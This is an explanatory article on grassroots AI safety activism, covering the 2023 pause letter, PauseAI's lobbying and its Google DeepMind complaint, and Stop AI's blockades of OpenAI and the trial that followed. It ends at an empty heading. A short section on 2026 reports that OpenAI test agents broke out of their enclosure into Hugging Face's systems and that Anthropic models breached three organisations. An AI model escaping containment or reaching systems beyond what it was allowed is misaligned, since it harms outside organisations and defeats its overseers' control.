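# Grassroots AI safety activism: protests, hunger strikes and campaigns to pause AI

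## How a call for a pause became a protest movement

Grassroots AI safety activists are volunteers, and small organisations that depend on them, who use public pressure to try to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. The movement took shape in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its methods include letters to members of parliament, marches, blockades and fasts. Most participants fear that companies will build AI systems nobody can control, but they disagree about what to demand and how far to go to get it.

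### Terms, and the argument for stopping

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few companies do this work, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Several aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. One possible route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which do the next round of research. AI could then advance faster than people can check the results. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future.

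The case for stopping starts from the way engineers make AI systems. They train a model on huge quantities of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably predict what it will do in a new situation. If a weak system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, they can switch it off and try again. A system more capable than its makers might prevent that. In Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec's interview study *Why They're Worried* (2023), Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that people revise ordinary software as good and bad things happen, whereas with AI there may be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". James Koppel, a software researcher also interviewed for the study, argued that even a 1 per cent chance that powerful AI eradicates humankind is reason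 enough not to pursue it.

Advocates of a halt therefore conclude that developers should learn how to assure control of superintelligence before they build it. Companies in a race have an incentive to build first, because whoever waits falls behind, so these advocates usually want a rule that binds all developers at once. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or who expects engineers to learn control by building systems and correcting them, has no reason to accept this conclusion.

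### The open letter of March 2023

The public campaign for a pause began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

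Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute clarified that it wanted neither a halt to AI research in general nor the withdrawal of products already on the market. It said a workable rule could cover training runs above some threshold of computation. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for them at a conference at Asilomar. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The letter had leaked early, the institute explained, and someone had maliciously added the names of people who had never signed.

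The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, but Struckman and Kupiec put the total above 50,000 within two months, so the true number is uncertain. No major AI company heeded the call, as Castanet reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, was quietly setting up his own AI company at the time.

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 of the letter's early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". A large majority did not expect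 the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies and, above all, the speed of AI development.

The interviewees signed to reach developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a professor in a psychiatry department, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Vardi valued it as a first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference" but that regulators would.

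The study is coursework and was not peer reviewed. Its sample over-represents people at MIT and people willing to answer students' emails, and it includes none of the tens of thousands who signed later. But it does cover some of the experts whose names gave the letter its standing, and most of them saw the letter as a way to get attention. It did get attention, but the companies could still ignore it because its backers had no way to impose consequences on them.

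### From a warning to a prohibition

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, announced a much shorter statement signed by leading scientists and executives (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its single sentence calls on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading developers also signed (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but no leader of Meta did.

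Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune remarked in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) that the new statement, at 22 words, hardly has more. But the new statement didn't ask anyone to stop anything, so an executive could sign it and still approve training runs. That fed a suspicion that the warning was a marketing ploy, a question the Los Angeles Times raised in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* gives the Center's narrower purpose, which was to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the severest risks seriously. The statement has been of lasting use to activists, who can quote the companies' own chief executives on the danger.

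The Future of Life Institute went much further than its call for a six-month pause when it released a new statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, denied that this was a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

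The signatories were an unusual mix. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton and Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Signature counts vary by date and page. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the statement's own site has shown 71,390, and the institute's list of letters shows 134,015.

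Futurism noted in *Steves Unite* that Altman, Amodei, Musk and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had not signed the call for an open-ended prohibition. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman had all signed the 2023 extinction statement, which was a warning, and Musk had signed the letter before it, which called for a six-month pause.

The institute released a US poll alongside the statement, in which 64 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The release supports only the weaker claim that 5 per cent of respondents supported unregulated development, since people can oppose unregulated development without opposing superintelligence.

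Critics also argue that if the United States stops and China carries on, the United States loses, so each country will race whatever it thinks of the danger. This objection is more serious for an open-ended prohibition than for a six-month pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument using a game between two states, each of which either races or pauses. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of what it has built, and then both states suffer. The outcome depends chiefly on C, the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

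Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. If C is above about 1.6, a state does better to pause when its rival also pauses. If C is above about 8.9, it does better to pause even when its rival races on. Between the two thresholds, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. The objection therefore holds only for governments that rate the danger low, which gives campaigners a reason to try to change how governments see the danger. The model comes from a preprint and covers a single round of play, and the 15 per cent is an estimate drawn from surveys of researchers. The seven authors, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

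### Outsiders, insiders and the six cases

Tegmark said in the Castanet article that he had written to the chief executives of all major US developers about the 2025 statement but hadn't expected them to sign. He wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. Getting the government to do so takes public pressure, and a list of signatories provides only some of it.

People inside the AI industry can put pressure on companies by threatening to withhold their labour. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019. In April 2018, for instance, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes such successes to a coherent shared culture and to the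 bargaining power of AI specialists, who were scarce and whose departure harmed a company. Volunteers outside the industry don't have this bargaining power, so they mostly use variations on four tactics: persuading voters and legislators, attracting media coverage, blocking entrances and refusing food.

Grassroots groups rely on unpaid members to do the work and appear in public. Research institutes pay specialists to publish and advise, and professional lobbies pay staff to persuade legislators, often in private meetings. Several organisations are hybrids. The Future of Life Institute is a think tank with more than 35 full-time staff, but it also gathers signatures from the public and in 2026 launched an $8 million advertising campaign in five US states, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Critics in Silicon Valley and the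 White House call its work "doomerism" and say it would slow innovation and help China. Different kinds of groups also act together. PauseAI, ControlAI and the institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Six cases show the range:

- PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, is a federation of volunteer groups in several countries. Its members hold lawful demonstrations and lobby politicians for an international treaty to pause frontier AI.
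- Stop AI, in the San Francisco Bay Area, practises civil disobedience, meaning public, nonviolent lawbreaking to change a law, policy or practice. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, and they want a permanent ban.
- In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. They wanted the race to end; in London they asked Google DeepMind to promise a halt if other developers halted too.
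- Several groups have organised marches and walkouts since 2023, in London, San Francisco and elsewhere, with demands that vary by organiser.
- ControlAI is a nonprofit with paid staff that supplies legislators in Britain and the United States with arguments and draft bills. Its head, Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, demands a worldwide prohibition of superintelligence and leaves other AI alone.
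- Organisations led by young people, of which Encode Justice in the United States is the best known, mostly seek regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* includes one that the two wrote together in October 2023, in favour of three US policies against current and future harms.

### What changed in 2026

Until 2026 the activists were mostly warning about things that had not happened yet. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their enclosure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Both companies then stopped some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's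 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Protest may or may not have contributed to these decisions, but outsiders were no longer the only ones proposing a pause. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. By that month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for the industry to "pace" development, which Miotti dismissed as useless against the threat of extinction. On 28 September Mark Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of frontier models. His *We must pressure AI companies* called for immediate limits on the companies' use of recursive self-improvement.

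## PauseAI: a federation of volunteers

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that inspired the group's name. Its members held their first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI wants a treaty that would let an international agency decide when developers may build more powerful systems.

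PauseAI has since become several organisations. PauseAI Global gives new national chapters their first funding and coordinates work across countries. The chapters include PauseAI UK, PauseAI France and PauseAI Germany. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) explains that the British group used to be a division of PauseAI Global, but chapters are now becoming separate legal entities that raise their own funds. In June 2026 Joseph Miller was running PauseAI UK, with Matilda da Rui as his deputy.

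PauseAI US is fully independent and cooperates with the other PauseAI groups only informally. Holly Elmore founded and leads it from Berkeley. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank.

PauseAI's national groups are small. In mid-2026 the director of PauseAI UK estimated that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and that perhaps 100 would turn up fairly reliably when asked. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups that spring, by one volunteer's account, and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year.

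### What volunteers do

PauseAI UK directs new members to Catalyse, an online platform that lists things they can do straight away and larger projects they can join or start. The organisation sets up a local group in any city with enough keen volunteers. Miller gives these groups three jobs. They deliver a standard talk on the risks of AI, which members can repeat for any audience. They lobby local politicians, preferably in person and with as many constituents as possible. They also advertise protests and arrange transport to them.

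American volunteers do similar work and sometimes improvise. At a conference in Washington in April 2026, one organiser described going to a music festival to talk to people waiting in line. Another had followed up with his representative's office for weeks until he won over the staff.

Many British members have never campaigned for anything before. Miller considers this a strength, because it interests journalists and makes the group more appealing to people who are not very political. He wants the group to keep a measured tone, stay strictly neutral between parties, and concentrate on human-level and superhuman AI. Volunteers may still start a conversation with job losses or autonomous weapons, which are easier to picture than extinction.

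PauseAI UK sees its main task as having something useful ready for people to do once they worry about superhuman AI, rather than alarming the public. In Miller's model, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry, and that amount varies across the population in a bell curve. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold without any help from PauseAI. This plan needs few resources, which suits a small group, but it makes PauseAI's growth depend on events it doesn't control.

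### Three training conferences and a rule against lawbreaking

The first PauseAI conference, or PauseCon, brought about 60 volunteers to London in June 2025 to learn organising and public speaking. Miller credits it with giving PauseAI Germany a new sense of purpose, after which the group got 150 professors to sign a petition. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded the next conference.

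PauseAI volunteers met in Brussels from 21 to 23 February 2026. They trained for two days and then held a public conference inside the European Parliament. Stuart Russell spoke, and so did Brando Benifei, a member of the parliament and a chief architect of the European Union's AI Act. Benifei argued that the code of practice under the Act could extend to AI systems that companies use internally before release. This gave PauseAI a European measure to lobby for, and several participants have since met their own representatives. PauseAI also planned a one-hour demonstration outside the parliament, around a large black box representing the opacity of frontier AI.

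PauseAI US held its own conference in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026 and devoted it to lobbying. The programme began with workshops on how to meet members of Congress, followed by meetings with participants' own House and Senate offices and then a demonstration outside the Capitol. One participant reported that the organisers booked meetings for at least 60 people, mostly with staff. The volunteers asked for a treaty first, and offered a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks as a more moderate option. The same participant found it hard to tell how well the meetings had gone, because being polite is part of a staffer's job.

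PauseAI forbids violence and lawbreaking. Elmore told Goldman that when the future founders of Stop AI pressed for civil disobedience, she "kicked them out". She said PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages so that nobody associates it with extreme views. In Brussels, the organisers got police permission and asked everyone to read a code of conduct before coming.

The day before the Washington conference opened, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect had posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. PauseAI condemned the attack, and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore, whose American group shares PauseAI's name but is independent, pointed out that the server was global and separate from the channels her organisation uses.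 She still had to answer reporters' questions about the suspect while preparing to meet members of Congress. PauseAI can choose its organisers and set rules for its events, but anyone can join its public server.

### The complaint against Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's most prominent campaign concerned a promise that Google had made about safety testing. On 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments published voluntary commitments by 16 companies, including Google (the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)). Two of them matter here. The wording comes from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy:

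- Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it. They should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their home governments.
- Under commitment VIII, companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing those risks.

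On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a safety report. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said that the company had not published a model card, the document in which it reports safety tests, because the release was "experimental". On 9 April Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, had tested the model. On 16 April Google published a short model card that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April it added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

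PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the spirit of commitment I and explicitly violated commitment VIII. The first charge is harder to prove than the second. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, the words "as appropriate" let companies judge which outside evaluations to consider, and the commitment sets no date for a report. It also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, even though DeepMind, the AI laboratory it bought in 2014, is based in London. Commitment VIII has no deadline either, but a company that declines to say whether a government tested its model has not explained the government's role.

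PauseAI protested outside DeepMind in King's Cross on 30 June 2025, officially over a late and incomplete safety report. The London conference was held the same month. Miller says this timing helps because people sign up more readily for a conference than for a protest, and organisers can then invite them to both. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* calls it the group's biggest protest up to then. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, in the Islington Tribune, reports that the protesters staged a mock trial of the company. At least some of them came because they feared extinction. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, told the newspaper that AI was going to "kill you and your kids".

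Volunteers then emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. When the group published it on 29 August, it had 63 signatures from politicians in more than ten parties. Fourteen signatories were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, 22 were peers and bishops, and 27 belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The best known included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

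The signatories asked Google DeepMind for three things, none of which was a pause. It should count a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls it. It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models. And for each release, it should name the government agencies and independent testers involved and say when they did their testing.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when TIME, which had the letter before publication, pressed for details, Google said it had given the institute the model only after the public release. It also named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

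Other companies had done no better, and some had done worse. When the letter came out, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI had announced that it would not write one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had picked Google because it was nearby. That was a sensible tactical choice for a group whose influence comes through British politicians, but it doesn't mean that Google was the worst offender.

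### The debate in Westminster Hall

On 10 December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second chamber of the House of Commons where members discuss subjects without voting on them. Miller says that PauseAI UK proposed and helped organise the debate, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) supports part of this. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate and had signed the August letter, thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for their help and urged colleagues to read the group's briefing.

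Mohamed spoke at length about loss of control and possible extinction, and complained that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. He called for an AI bill and perhaps a select committee, but not for a pause. Other members, who had three minutes each, raised their own concerns. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, worried that companies do not fully understand their models, then turned to gender bias and apps that generate fake nude images. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, reported that the technology secretary had promised legislation where needed but had not committed to an AI bill.

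PauseAI UK gained a lasting working relationship with Mohamed from the debate, and he later tabled one of its proposed amendments to a cyber security bill. The group has few such contacts, however. Its director recalls that when it screened a documentary about Californian AI legislation in Parliament in October 2025, the audience included two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff.

### Did the letter win early access to Gemini 3 Pro?

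A couple of months after the letter, Google seems to have given the AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, though there is little public confirmation. Miller lists this under the letter among PauseAI UK's achievements but does not say the letter caused it. A parliamentary question from January 2026 presupposes the access, and the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

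The argument for crediting the letter is that giving the institute the next model late as well would have embarrassed Google and been easy for PauseAI to exploit. Google had just admitted to a magazine that it had shown the institute a major model too late, and 63 politicians in the UK, where DeepMind has its headquarters, had signed the letter criticizing that model's testing.

But the signatories had asked Google to say who tested its models and when, not to give testers early access. Google could have met that request while still sharing its models late. In early April, almost three months before the protest and nearly five before the letter, Fortune (2025) had also accused Google of breaking its promises. Google could therefore have been responding to bad press that it would have had without either of them.

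Another possibility is that Google was returning to its usual practice. DeepMind says it has worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023 (Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). If that testing usually happened before release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a lapse, perhaps due to hurry, and the next model would probably have gone to the institute with or without a letter. On 11 December, the day after the Westminster Hall debate, the company and the institute also announced an agreement to extend their cooperation from testing to research. Such agreements take longer than a day to negotiate, so the debate can't have produced this one. If talks were under way in the autumn, they gave Google a separate reason to cooperate.

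A change in internal rules is a weaker explanation. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for assessing severe risks, in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025), shortly after the letter. But an earlier revision, in February 2025, did not prevent the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later.

The institute's records could settle much of this. If they showed that Google had routinely shared its earlier Gemini models before release, the letter probably made little difference. If Google had never done so, something changed between March and November 2025, and the letter would be a plausible cause. Without those records, the most one can reasonably claim is that the letter made early access somewhat more likely.

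PauseAI can more credibly claim a smaller result, which is that Google disclosed more about the outside testing of its models. In April Google would not tell Fortune whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, shortly before the letter appeared, it told TIME that the institute had tested the model after its release, and it named the other testers. In December Isaac and Larter named the same three outside firms in connection with the testing of Gemini 3. That meets part of the letter's third request. The campaign has not slowed the development of any model, and Miller doesn't claim it has. He values such campaigns because they improve safety a little and make politicians more willing to listen when PauseAI asks for a pause.

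### Two routes to a pause

Miller describes two ways in which PauseAI UK might succeed, and the group is working towards both.

On the first route, it would become a special-interest lobby with 10,000 dedicated volunteers. About 20 of them would live in each MP's constituency, and they would write, call and turn up together for meetings whenever AI was on the agenda. After an alarming incident, they would contact every major newspaper so that reports mentioned a global pause. Miller's model is the American sugar lobby. He quotes a politician whose phone rang for five weeks because people who made pumps, plugs or boxes for the sugar industry thought he was threatening their jobs.

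The sugar workers stood to lose their own wages soon, whereas PauseAI volunteers are trying to prevent a harm that would fall on everybody at an uncertain date. People rarely make phone calls for five weeks about that sort of harm, and on AI the companies have the concentrated financial interest. PauseAI UK would also need about a hundred times as many dependable volunteers as it has. Its director gave the group roughly a 20 per cent chance of reaching 10,000 such volunteers before AI transforms society, or about 50 per cent if it had ten staff. To reach that number, he lowered the threshold for counting as a dedicated volunteer to five hours a month, including events.

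On the second route, PauseAI becomes a mass movement. Its protests keep doubling in size about every seven months, as Miller says they very roughly have so far, and new chapters open in every major British city. Then a serious but survivable AI catastrophe frightens millions of people. PauseAI UK calls a march, a million people come to Westminster, and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause.

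Growth alone would be too slow for the timelines that most PauseAI members fear. Miller counted around 300 people at the London march of February 2026, and a crowd that doubled every seven months would take almost seven years to grow from that size to a million. The route to a pause therefore depends on a catastrophe bad enough to bring people into the streets but one that still leaves time to negotiate. PauseAI can prepare by having chapters, trained organisers and a sign-up page ready, but it can't know whether such an event will come, or whether the public would then demand a pause or something milder.

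Either route ends with a British government that wants a treaty, but most of the companies the treaty would have to stop are American or Chinese. Miller replies that Britain has unusual influence for a country of its size, because DeepMind has its headquarters there and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023. That influence might be enough to start negotiations, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to agree to a treaty.

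## Stop AI: the blockades of OpenAI and the trial that followed

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter left PauseAI over its ban on lawbreaking and founded Stop AI, a more confrontational group, in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. They demanded a permanent ban on both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

### How the founders left PauseAI

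Kirchner, who was in his twenties and had moved from Seattle, first ran social media accounts and protests under the name "No AGI". He and PauseAI US held a lawful protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024. Reichstadter, a father of two in his forties, had more experience of civil disobedience. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*).

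Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter, doesn't mention the expulsion that Holly Elmore describes. In Morgan's account, the men met through PauseAI, found that they both favoured civil resistance, and formed their own group because PauseAI did not allow it. The two sides differ on who ended the relationship, but they agree that they fell out over illegal protest. In a press release quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Kirchner said that PauseAI might look radical to people in technology but not to the general public, and that the same was true of stopping AGI altogether.

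Stop AI's members drew on Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), a catalogue of tactics that includes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. They were hostile to much of the AI safety world. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good per unit of money or time, and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic.

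### The blockades

Stop AI began its blockades of OpenAI in September 2024. According to its notice for a trial it expected in January 2025, members blocked the road in front of one OpenAI office on 12 September and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. Stop AI also wrote in the notice that Kirchner and Reichstadter planned to argue in their defence that OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone". The trial did not take place as planned, and the two men went on protesting.

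By then Wynd Kaufmyn had joined them. She had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years and met the founders at a protest in support of Palestinians. She told Morgan that she saw AI as another case of corporations running the world without caring what happens to people.

The blockade that led to a conviction took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, outside OpenAI's offices on Third Street. Stop AI had announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, and police arrested three, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The fullest account is the prosecution's, in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called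 911 to have them removed. Officers told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cited them and had the chain cut.

On the pavement they were offered, the protesters could have kept their banners, their audience and their view of the building, giving up only the obstruction. But obstruction was Stop AI's aim, which separates this action from an ordinary demonstration. The offer later made it harder to argue that the protesters had no lawful alternative.

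### A subpoena for Sam Altman

In November 2025 an investigator served Sam Altman with a subpoena, a legal order to appear as a witness, while Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The investigator worked for the city's Public Defender's Office, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. The office said it had already tried to serve the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

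Stop AI celebrated on social media and said its trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people considered whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. Altman would have been a valuable witness because he had once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". Jurors who might distrust a protester's fears could have heard the head of OpenAI confirm under oath that he shared some of them.

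Altman never testified. His lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena, and on 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. The court quashed the subpoena in December. Members of the group blamed Kirchner, who had missed a hearing where the subpoena was due to be discussed, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Kirchner's absence may have hurt the case, but it can't have settled the matter that day, because Evangelista deferred the decision.

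### November 2025

Kirchner missed the hearing because he had disappeared, after a week in which Stop AI split. The account of that week comes mainly from his former colleagues, and Kirchner has not given his own.

On 28 October, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. The group's protesters had been warning on banners and in chants that AI would kill everyone. Hall believed the danger was real, but he thought people stop listening when they become too frightened, and he wanted a more hopeful message. At a planning meeting on 16 November, Kirchner objected to the wording for a coming demonstration and walked out. According to Hall, Kirchner asked him that evening for access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall went to hospital, where staff examined him for concussion.

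Kirchner apologised the next day. According to Hall, Kirchner also said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled him and kept him away from its funds, and members told the police they were worried about what he might do. They were still in touch with him on the Thursday evening. Early on Friday 21 November he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and he did not come to court that day. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. His bicycle was gone, but he had left his phone and laptop behind. They called the police again and warned the security teams of the large AI companies.

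OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. Its communications team claimed in a message that Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to employees. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and murder people. A police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that he owned a weapon or could get one. A senior member of OpenAI's security team wrote the same day that there was no sign of "active threat activity". Stop AI's members had called 911, so some of the alarm may have started with their warning.

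No attack followed. Hall spent weeks searching the hills around the Bay for Kirchner, afraid he might harm others or himself. Friends said Kirchner had been under great strain and was preoccupied with the thought that AI could kill his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. At a press conference that day, she turned to the camera and asked him to get in touch.

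Morgan writes that the other founder, Reichstadter, left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, whereas Stop AI says it removed both founders that year. If Morgan has the month right, Reichstadter had no formal role in Stop AI when he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic in September. But in 2026 he spoke at Stop AI's press conference on the steps of City Hall, and a local reporter described him as currently affiliated with the group.

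### Stop AI under new leaders

Within months of losing its founders, Stop AI moved to shared leadership. Kaufmyn joined a leadership council, and by April 2026 the group had five co-leaders. Members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for mass civil disobedience, were mentoring them. Extinction Rebellion tries to protect its activists from exhaustion and despair through what it calls regenerative culture. Kaufmyn told Morgan that Stop AI wanted a stronger internal culture so it could reach more people outside the movement.

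Organisers also broadened their message beyond extinction to include surveillance, autonomous weapons, lost jobs and the resources AI consumes. The group's last public event of 2025 was a lantern vigil at City Hall, where a speaker prayed for the safety of people who work at AI companies and called their lives sacred.

In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house. Stop AI, which was committed to nonviolence, said the suspect had joined its public forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader, told Goldman that some members were now anxious about being linked to the attack. She thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gave people "something other than violence to do".

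The group kept protesting at AI companies and in March joined a local demonstration called Stop the AI Race. A photograph by Cull (2026) shows members speaking to the press outside a federal courthouse on 18 May, after a judge dismissed Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The necessity defence

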